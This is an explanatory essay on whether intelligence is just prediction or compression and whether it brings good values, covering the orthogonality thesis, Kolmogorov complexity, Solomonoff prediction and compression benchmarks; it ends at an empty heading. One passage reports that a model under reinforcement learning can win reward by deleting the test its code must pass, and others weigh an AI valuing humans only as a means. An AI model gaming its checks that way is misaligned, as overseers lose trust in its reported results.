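# Is superintelligence only better prediction or compression, and does intelligence bring good values with it?

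## The two claims and the words they depend on

Two claims about natural and artificial minds often appear together in discussions of advanced AI. The prediction view is that intelligence is only the ability to predict or, equivalently, to compress data (to store it in fewer bits without losing any of it). The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants, so a highly intelligent agent could pursue justice or the production of paperclips.

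Both claims bear on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If superintelligence is only very good prediction, then machine learning is on a direct path to it, because the field has become extremely good at training machines to predict. If intelligence does not determine goals, nobody can count on a superintelligence to be benevolent just because it is intelligent. Together, the claims also raise the question of whether the prediction view, if true, would establish the orthogonality thesis.

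### Intelligence as prediction

The idea that prediction is the basic principle of intelligence goes back at least to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends it at book length in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which Antikythera hosts online. In the introduction to the Antikythera edition, he asks whether intelligence is a side effect of "solving" prediction or whether the two are "actually equivalent", and answers that they are equivalent.

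Prediction in this debate means assigning probabilities to observations not yet seen. The book's leading example is next-word prediction on Gboard, the keyboard for Android phones. Agüera y Arcas's team began work on the models for it in 2015. Some next words are easy to predict. A program that only counts which words follow which in a large body of text will predict "Dumpty" after "Humpty". Others are much harder. To complete a sentence giving the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, a system needs the height of the mountain and the thickness of a penny, and has to divide the first by the second (the answer is nearly four million). Another example concerns a woman named Jen, who has not gone outside for days since her dog died, and whose friends decide to do something about it. Finishing that sentence well requires guessing what the friends think Jen feels.

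Agüera y Arcas imagines attaching five multiple-choice answers to each such sentence, so that random guessing scores 20% and full understanding scores 100%. Any exam that people can write down fits this form, including professional exams in law and medicine. Predicting the next word, which looks like a narrow task, therefore includes every task that a person could do at a keyboard.

For years, engineers agreed that a real AI would predict text well, but almost none of them expected that training a system to predict text would produce one, because reasoning and common sense seemed to require something extra in the code. Agüera y Arcas changed his mind because of LaMDA, a 2021 Google model that had a generic design and learned from a massive body of internet text. It passed a good number of aptitude tests and could hold an interesting, if imperfect, conversation without any special code for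 reasoning or common sense.

The book's definition of intelligence is wider than its slogan, however. In the preface, Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future", and influencing the future sounds like more than predicting it. In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he connected the two by saying that a brain predicts several possible futures, each conditional on something its owner might do, and picks the best one. On this account, acting is a kind of prediction, which is a substantial claim that needs its own defence. The prediction view therefore has a strict reading, on which intelligence is only assigning accurate probabilities, and a broad reading, on which it also includes choosing among predicted futures.

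### How language models learn

Large language models now provide the most direct test of both claims. Developers build them in stages, starting with pretraining. They feed the model a vast amount of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

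The logarithm discourages overconfidence. Suppose developers instead rewarded a model with the probability it gave to the true answer, and the evidence supported a probability of 0.8 for a blue sky and 0.2 for a grey one. Giving those probabilities would earn an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Giving blue a probability of 1 would earn 0.8, so the reward would teach overconfidence. Under log loss, giving blue a probability of 1 brings an infinite penalty if the sky is grey, and the average penalty is lowest when the model gives blue a probability of 0.8.

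*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that another advantage of the logarithmic score is that it comes out the same whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Its larger point is that prediction has an objective standard, because there is only one reality to predict. Two minds that start from the same information will therefore tend towards the same predictions as they improve.

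A pretrained model generates text by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. The result resembles the training data, which may not be what developers want, so they train the model further. Agüera y Arcas (2022) described this process for LaMDA in *Daedalus*. Its developers took a few thousand sample turns of conversation and labelled possible replies as good or bad on qualities such as sensibleness and specificity. For a question about the model's favourite island in the world, they labelled a reply choosing Hawaii as good and "Probably the one on the north island" as bad.

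Later models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Elon Musk's company xAI, which released Grok 4 in 2025, first trained it to predict the next token in mathematics, code and other data. Then, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI applied reinforcement learning to the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and trained it to use tools. The scorer is often an automatic verifier. In a 2026 interview with Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel said that a verifier checks whether the model has solved a puzzle, and that the model can get the reward by solving it or by cheating, for instance by deleting the test that its code was supposed to pass.

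Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text, so no one has to decide what the right next word was. In reinforcement learning, developers decide what to reward, and training reinforces whatever their scorer accepts. Current language models go through both stages, so their abilities are not straightforward evidence of what prediction alone can do, and their apparent values are not straightforward evidence of what values intelligence alone brings.

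### What an agent wants and how well it gets it

The orthogonality thesis holds that, apart from a few weak constraints, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines, like these axes, are at right angles. Bostrom gives the examples of an AI whose only basic aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. On this view, such an aim would not limit how intelligent the AI could be.

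A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. The difference matters for Musk's hopes for Grok. On the podcast, he argued that an AI whose mission is to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, since humans are more interesting than rocks. Understanding is the final goal here, and humanity's survival is instrumental to it. Patel asked why such an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little and lose it a great deal of information. That may be so, but an AI that valued humanity for its own sake would not need this calculation, and one that valued humanity only as a means would have reason to drop that goal as soon as it found a better means.

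"Intelligence" is the more misleading of the two terms. Bostrom uses it roughly in the sense of instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This instrumental intelligence is the skill of finding effective means to whatever ends an agent has. To show how little it involves, Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. He would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and asks the reader to accept only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man could, for example, schedule all his painful operations for Tuesdays, months ahead, without making any planning errors.

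General intelligence is broader and covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on what to want. Someone with general intelligence can ask whether Tuesdays are special, and may be embarrassed to find that they aren't. An agent with only instrumental intelligence has no reason to ask unless the answer would help it get something it already wants.

"Superintelligence" has the same double meaning. An intellect that outdoes humans in virtually all domains of interest would presumably outdo them at moral philosophy, if that is a domain of interest. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes a superintelligent agent more narrowly, as one whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds that of any human. Such an agent might still be poor at other things, since abilities do not have to rise together. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson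 and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line, and expect it to be superhuman in some capacities and subhuman in others.

There also appears to be a gap between knowing what is right and being moved to do it. Agüera y Arcas observes that tests of moral judgment fit the fill-in-the-blank form too, though with some subjectivity. A language model could complete every such test as a wise person would. That would show that the model can tell what a wise person would say, much as an experienced swindler can tell which of his schemes an honest man would refuse. David Hume thought the gap was real: beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Saying that a machine "understands ethics" could therefore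 mean that it knows what is right or that it is moved to do it.

### From prediction to independence

Accepting the prediction view often leads people to accept the orthogonality thesis. On the strict reading, a prediction is a set of probabilities, which ranks outcomes by how likely they are and not by how good they are. If intelligence consists only of making such predictions, it contains no goals, and making a system more intelligent adds none. Any goals the system has must come from somewhere else, so it would seem that any degree of intelligence can go with any goals.

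Decision theory offers a standard way to write this down. Let P(o | a) be the probability that an agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and let U(o) be its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose an engineer and a saboteur at a dam in a flood agree that it has a 90% chance of holding if the gates are opened and a 40% chance if they stay shut. The engineer assigns a value of 1 to the dam holding and 0 to it bursting. Opening the gates is then worth 0.9 and leaving them shut 0.4, so the engineer opens them. The saboteur assigns 0 to the dam holding and 1 to it bursting. Opening the gates is then worth 0.1 and leaving them shut 0.6, so the saboteur leaves them shut. Better hydrology would give both of them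 more accurate probabilities, but they would still disagree about the gates.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It bases a similar division on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from the mathematical theory of choice. Roughly, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources by its own standards or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. The supplement's example of inefficiency is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If he still believes this when he is later offered the same grapes for almost nothing, he turns them down and misses a meal, because his failure to get what he wanted has distorted his prediction of how they taste. An efficient mind keeps its beliefs separate from its desires, so observation can correct its beliefs while its utility function remains what the supplement calls "a completely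 free parameter".

That argument concludes that intelligence and goals are independent, and it does not need the premise that intelligence is only prediction. The supplement treats intelligence as prediction plus steering, which means bringing about some outcomes rather than others, and the ability to steer leaves open which outcomes to steer toward. Bostrom's definition also goes beyond prediction, since it includes planning and means-ends reasoning, which involve looking for an action that will bring about some end. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent because an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if the prediction view is false.

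The inference from the prediction view to the orthogonality thesis requires intelligence without goals, and only the strict reading, in which intelligence just produces probabilities, describes it that way. Agüera y Arcas ties intelligence to life, and holds that living things predict and influence the future mainly to continue existing. Intelligence of that kind already includes something very like a goal, so it doesn't support the inference.

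## Why predicting data and compressing it are the same problem

The prediction view treats predicting data and compressing it as one ability. A good code makes files smaller by giving short descriptions to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages, so designing one requires predicting which messages are likely. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out the exact relation between a message's probability and the length of its code in 1948.

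### From probabilities to bits

A string of k bits can take 2^k values, so identifying one of eight equally likely symbols takes 3 bits. Each symbol has probability 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) is 3. When some symbols are more likely than others, a code can save bits on average by giving the more common ones shorter codewords, as Morse code does by using a single dot for E.

Short codewords are in limited supply, however. The receiver has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If A has the codeword 0, every other codeword must start with 1, so A takes half of the supply. In general, a codeword of L bits takes a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). Probabilities also add up to 1, and the code with the lowest average length gives each symbol a share equal to its probability p, which makes its codeword −log₂ p bits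 long. The average of this length over everything a source might produce is the source's entropy, and Shannon proved that no such code can have a lower average.

Suppose the alphabet has eight letters, A to H, and the message is CAB. A model with no information about which letters are likely gives each one a probability of 1/8, so each letter takes 3 bits and the message takes 9. A better model gives C a probability of 1/2, then A a probability of 1/4 after C, then B a probability of 1/8 after CA. The letters now take 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. A model that gave each letter of the message in turn a probability of 1/2 would need only 3 bits.

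These costs are the log losses on each letter. The probabilities multiply (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64), so their logarithms add, and −log₂(1/64) is 6. For a message x₁…xₙ of any length:

code length ≈ −log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t.

The right-hand side is the total log loss, which pretraining reduces in a language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers already train language models with a "maximum-compression objective", whether or not anyone uses the models to compress data.

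### Arithmetic coding

A code that handles one letter at a time must use a whole number of bits for each. A letter with a probability of 0.9 should need only about 0.15 bits, but its codeword takes at least 1. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, avoids this waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in alphabetical order, giving each letter a width equal to its probability. It keeps the part that belongs to the letter that actually occurs, divides that part using the model's next set of probabilities, and so on. With the model that needs 6 bits, CAB goes like this:

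- The model gives A and B 1/8 each and C 1/2, so C's part runs from 1/4 to 3/4.
- After C, the model gives A 1/4. A comes first in the alphabet, so its part is the bottom quarter of C's, from 1/4 to 3/8.
- After CA, the model gives A and B 1/8 each. B's part is the second eighth of what is left, from 17/64 to 18/64.

The final interval has a width of 1/64, the product of the three probabilities. In binary, the numbers from 17/64 up to 18/64 are exactly those that begin 0.010001, so the encoder sends the six bits 010001. A receiver who has the same model and knows the message has three letters can repeat the divisions. The number 17/64 lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so the message starts with C. It lies in the bottom quarter of that range, so A comes next, and dividing once more gives B.

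This example works out neatly because the interval lines up with a binary fraction. When an interval doesn't, the encoder has to find a smaller binary interval that fits inside it. This adds at most 2 bits to the whole message, which hardly matter on a long text.

Code lengths also show how much a model's log loss rises when it misstates its probabilities. If the sky again has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey, a code based on those probabilities uses 0.32 bits on a blue day and 2.32 on a grey one, or 0.72 on average. If the model instead gives blue a 95% probability, the code uses a quarter of a bit less on each blue day but 2 bits more on each grey one, and the average rises to 0.92. If the model gives blue a 50% probability, the code uses 1 bit every day.

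The same holds for any true probabilities p and stated probabilities q. The average waste is Σ p log₂(p/q), a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can never be negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z, and so

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0.

The waste is zero only when q equals p. Code lengths also explain the logarithm's other advantage, that splitting a question in two leaves the total score unchanged. Treating a message as two halves should not change how much information it holds.

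Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly has an average loss equal to the entropy of the data. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, point out that language has an entropy above zero because writers have some freedom in how they continue a text. This entropy therefore limits both how accurate any language model can become and how far anyone can compress language.

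### The shortest program

The code lengths so far leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decode anything. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, say that the total should strictly include the bits for the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), though these become negligible if the model compresses enough data. If the decoder's size didn't count, anyone could shrink a novel to a single bit by building the novel into the decoder. Alternatively, as Delétang and colleagues explain, the sender and receiver can both train the same model from scratch as the data arrive. The total then includes the training program instead of the parameters.

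Kolmogorov complexity, which the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s, counts the whole cost at once. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program written in bits, and U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The program contains both the compressed data and the instructions for unpacking them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. A program for the random digits has to contain the digits themselves, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could exploit.

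Most strings, like the random digits, can barely be compressed. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits. Compression and prediction work only because the data people care about are far more regular than a typical string.

K depends on the choice of U, but usually only slightly. A program for one computer will run on another with an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference matters little for a long file, but it can dominate the complexity of a short one. It is also possible to contrive a machine that has a particular string built in and so gives it a complexity of 1, however complicated the string is. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines by assuming that the reference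 machine is "natural", and admit that the word has no rigorous definition.

No program can compute K for every string. The obvious method is to run all programs, shortest first, until one outputs x, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. No other method works either. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K for any string. A slightly longer program could then use it to check strings one by one and print the first whose K exceeds two million bits. That is a contradiction, because no program shorter than two million bits can print that string. It is much easier to find an upper limit on K, such as the combined length of a compressed copy of the string and its decompressor.

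### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a way to turn short programs into predictions. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, one coin flip per bit, and letting it run them as a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the chance that the computer's output starts with x:

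M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The sum counts each program once, without any unused bits that might follow it. The probability that the symbol a comes after x is M(xa)/M(x). After a long run of 01010101, a short program that prints 01 forever has much more weight than a longer one that prints the same run and then switches to something else. The predictor therefore gives a high probability to the pattern continuing, but always leaves some probability for a change.

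Rathmanner and Hutter derive this preference for simplicity, rather than assuming it, by treating all programs of some large length N as equally likely. There are 2^(N−L) ways to pad a program of L bits to that length without changing what it prints, so its weight is 2^(N−L)/2^N = 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves that weight. The shortest program for x therefore tends to dominate the sum, and −log₂ M(x) stays close to K(x), with a gap that grows at most logarithmically with the length of x. The ideal predictor's total log loss on a string is thus nearly the length of the string's best possible compression.

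The case for calling this predictor ideal rests on an inequality. Suppose that the data come from some source μ, a probability distribution that a program can compute. Apart from a constant factor, M is also a weighted mixture of all such sources, in which μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). So M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

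Compressing data with Solomonoff's predictor M never takes more than K(μ) bits beyond what would be needed if the source were known from the start, however long the data are. Those extra bits are extra log loss, and a limit on extra log loss also limits squared error. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives Solomonoff's result in terms of squared error. The expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones, over all possible symbols and all time steps to infinity, is at most K(μ) × ln 2. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most 693, or an average of less than 0.0007 per observation over a million observations.

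The bound limits the total error but not how late errors can occur, and it can be very loose. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one random 512 by 512 pixel colour image forever. The source takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the bound allows millions of errors, although any reasonable predictor would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. The paper proves a tighter bound that accounts for what the predictor has already seen. This bound limits the total error on the sequence to a constant, however complex the image.

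Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. Calculating M(x) would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and the programs that never stop again make this impossible. One can run more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no way to tell how close it is. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which adds the choice of actions to Solomonoff's predictor, cannot be run exactly either. Real predictors must use a much narrower range of explanations, so the bound does not apply to them.

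### When a good compressor makes a bad predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, but turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. The natural approach is to compute probabilities from file sizes. If a compressor turns x into a file of ℓ(x) bits, then the next symbol a gets the weight 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xa)). A symbol that makes the file 1 bit longer gets 1/2, and one that makes it 5 bits longer gets 1/32. With Kolmogorov complexity in place of file size, the same formula gives Solomonoff's predictor.

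Real compressors generate data poorly. Delétang and colleagues gave gzip, a standard compression program, the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and used its file sizes to generate the right half. They did the same with the probabilities from Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier. One reason for the poor results is that each generated pixel becomes input for the next, so small errors accumulate. Another is specific to gzip, which saves space by replacing repeated stretches of data with references to a dictionary. Continuing the file with a whole dictionary entry might add very little to its compressed size, but a method that tries one byte at a time will miss that option.

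*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) identifies another source of error. Codewords have whole numbers of bits, so the recipe can only produce weights that are powers of 2. If each symbol is really 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, but both weights come out as 1/2, the predictor loses about 0.03 bits per symbol, or about 29,000 bits over a million symbols.

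Their main result establishes which compressors do match good language models. They call a compressor monotone if it preserves dictionary order, so that whenever one text comes before another, its codeword also comes before the other's. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out its intervals in alphabetical order. The theorem measures both kinds of system against the entropy of the source, which is the lowest possible average for log loss and code length alike:

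- Given a language model whose expected log loss on a complete text is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a monotone compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of it.
- Given a monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a language model that is also within δ bits of it.

The theorem requires that no codeword be the beginning of another. It also requires that encoding, decoding and calculating the next token's probability all run in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

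To build the language model, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits to the decompressor, much as Solomonoff's scheme feeds coin flips to a computer. A text with a codeword of L bits comes out with a probability of at least 2^(−L), so the model's log loss on that text is at most L. Finding the probability of the next token is harder, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that begin in a certain way. Those texts are next to each other in dictionary order, like the words that begin with "pre". If the compressor preserves this order, the random strings that decode to them also form a single block. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, quickly finds the two ends of the block, and the block's size gives the texts' total probability. If the compressor doesn't preserve the order, the strings may be scattered among astronomically many others.

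The order requirement is necessary if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most researchers expect that they do, and modern cryptography relies on them. A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

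Suppose a file consists of 2n pseudorandom bits followed by the n-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again. The compressed file is then n bits long, which is exactly the entropy. A predictor reading from left to right reaches the seed only at the end. Until then, an efficient predictor can't tell the bits from coin flips, so it loses about 1 bit on each. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for large n, the expected loss of any efficient predictor exceeds the entropy by almost n bits or more. Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't have this problem, because with unlimited time it can try every seed. The gap between compression and prediction appears only when computation is limited, as it is for every real system.

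If one-way functions do not exist, the order requirement becomes unnecessary, apart from a small error, and any efficient compressor yields a good predictor. (The exact condition concerns a slightly weaker kind of one-way function.)

Mazor and colleagues think their result explains why predictors made from compressors have done so badly in practice, but for gzip it is probably only part of the explanation. The theorem rules out a conversion that works for every compressor, but photographs are not pseudorandom files, and gzip is a weak compressor. Badger and Neligeorge report that it needs 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.85 for methods based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

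The result counts more strongly against the claim that intelligence is prediction "or, equivalently," compression. The compressor that keeps only the seed compresses the pseudorandom files as well as possible, yet no efficient method can turn it into a good predictor of them. Anyone who identifies intelligence with compression therefore has to give it the highest rating on those files, but someone who identifies intelligence with prediction does not.

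## Whether better compression means more intelligence

A language model that predicts text better also compresses it better, but whether this makes the model more intelligent is a separate question. Supporters of the idea first argued for it from the properties of an ideal compressor. Researchers have since used language models to test it on real compressors.

### The argument from ideal compression

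Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that ideal text compression would be enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. An ideal compressor needs the true probability P(s) of every string s that people might write. A machine with those probabilities can answer a question q by picking each possible answer a with probability

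P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. People's own answers follow the same probabilities by definition, so nothing in the machine's answers gives it away. Mahoney assumes at first that the judge and the human contestant share a single set of probabilities. Real people differ, but this only helps the machine, because the judge will expect some variation.

One objection is that people understand text well but are very bad at compressing it. Mahoney replied that people already do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail at the coding, which requires the decoder to reproduce exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. Computers can do this easily, but a person's judgments vary from one moment to the next.

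Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, funds the Hutter Prize, a contest based on the same idea. Its web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes smarter compressors as "a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, and must be able to restore it exactly. Their programs don't have to work on any other file, but the size of the program counts towards the total. If the record is L bytes and a new entry totals S bytes, the winner receives €500,000 × (L − S)/L. The minimum award is €5,000, so an entry has to improve on the record by at least 1%. The record is now about 110 MB, or 0.88 bits per byte, and the prize has paid out €29,945 in all.

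Mahoney believed that a program that compressed this file as well as people can predict it would have solved the problem of language modelling. Shannon had estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on experiments in which people guessed a text letter by letter, and Mahoney put the figure at about 1. The prize record is already lower than that, but the two numbers are hard to compare because Shannon's texts contained only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive formatting code. Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people would predict the file.

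Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known modern form in 2023. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes him describing language use as a "projection of the world onto text". Text has the patterns it has because of facts about the world, including what people want and how objects behave. A compressor that represents only which words tend to go together will make prediction errors that it could avoid by representing those facts, so it has to represent them to compress better. Sutskever's example is a detective story. The culprit's name on the last page depends on who lied and why, so predicting it takes more than word associations.

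The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Picking the culprit from eight equally likely suspects saves 3 bits in a novel that takes several hundred thousand bits to encode, so a compressor could miss the point of the plot and still get almost the same average score. These small savings do add up over the many such cases in training texts, but a compression score still weights each ability by how many bits it saves on the chosen text, which may have little to do with how much the ability matters.

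A compressor can also do well without uncovering everything that produced the data. Mahoney imagines a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". A very short program could generate the file, but anyone without the key would have to guess it or break the cipher to compress the file at all. Sutskever's argument is therefore strongest for facts that leave many traces an efficient learner can find in the text.

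### What the measurements found

If compression depends on a general ability, a model that compresses text well should also compress other data well. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Chinchilla 70B, which was trained on books, web pages and code. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces, then compressed the pieces using arithmetic coding and the model's predictions. For comparison, they used gzip, the image format PNG, the audio format FLAC, and small transformers trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

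| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its parameters | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better results, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.) If its own size isn't counted, Chinchilla beat formats that engineers had designed for pictures and sound. The small transformer compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of everything else. Chinchilla's compression improved as it read further into each piece, so it was picking up the patterns of unfamiliar data. That ability is general but perhaps modest, because a model can save a lot of bits in a patch of 2,048 pixels by learning that neighbouring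 pixels look alike, without recognising anything in the picture.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports a more direct test from 2024, using 31 public models that newer ones have long since overtaken. The researchers measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They used roughly 100 million characters of each kind of text, and chose text from between June and October 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

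Overall, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. The typical distance from the line was 3.1 percentage points, about as much as rewording the questions can change a score. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not suit the test, such as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. They also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics results because the models appeared to have been trained on benchmark questions. These models scored better than their compression predicted, which suggests that a compression test on new text is harder to cheat on than a published exam.

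*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) extended the comparison to 56 open models and took into account how much computation each one uses. Its measure is roughly the number of bits a model saves per token, divided by the logarithm of the number of calculations it makes per token. Again, models that were better at compressing a certain kind of text tended to be more able in the same area. On code, Google's Gemma 3 models scored 0.04 on the measure, while three rival series scored above 0.15. On a programming benchmark, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 25.7, and smaller models from the rival series scored between 57 and 62.

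However, the biggest influence on the measure is how a model splits text into tokens. A model with longer tokens saves more bits on each one, even if it doesn't predict the text any better. Longer tokens may well make the model cheaper to run, but they are not a good reason to call it more intelligent.

Many language models now work as agents that can search for documents and run other programs. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to such systems as a whole. The sender and receiver share a model and its tools, and only the message that passes between them counts toward the compressed size. In one experiment, encoding the moves of 100 online chess games took 9.8 bits per move with the model alone and 6.5 with a program that listed the legal moves. In another, the answers to a set of questions took 24.5 bits each without documents and 6.2 with relevant ones.

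These figures measure how much a tool contributes, which a success rate may not show when a task is so hard that every system fails. They are less convincing as a measure of intelligence, because they don't count information the receiver already has. Relevant documents largely supply the answer, and a system that had stored every question with its answer would need no message at all. A list of legal moves makes the next move easier to predict without helping anyone choose a good one.

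### Does the correlation show that they are the same thing?

Compression and benchmark scores could be correlated because of a common cause, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The 31 models in the 2024 study were all language models that had learned by predicting text, and larger models with more training tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks. Huang and colleagues reply that their models differed in size, training data and the way they split up text, and that two with unusual designs fitted the line as well as the rest. This makes it unlikely that the correlation is peculiar to one model family, but it does not rule out a common cause. A correlation within one broad type of system also cannot show what intelligence is in every other type.

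Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, provides a better test because it moves compression and ability in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues found that it makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, even though it makes them better at following instructions and at other tasks. The damage was greater in recent models, whose developers use more elaborate reinforcement learning. In the 36-billion-parameter version of Seed-OSS, for example, the measure of compression fell from 0.176 to 0.160. If intelligence were simply the ability to compress ordinary text, these models would have become less intelligent as they became better at reasoning.

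Defenders of the compression view can answer that post-training changes what a model predicts. An assistant becomes somewhat worse at predicting random web pages and better at predicting good replies to requests, so it still compresses, but the relevant data are now the good replies. That is a fair description, and it also explains why compression correlates with test scores only when the compressed text suits the test.

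Any ability with a correct answer can be described as giving that answer a high probability, so one can always find some data that a more able system compresses better. Compression therefore does not define intelligence by itself, because someone still has to choose which data count. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, among models of a similar kind, how well a model compresses text from some area is a good indicator of its ability in that area.

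### The cost of a large model

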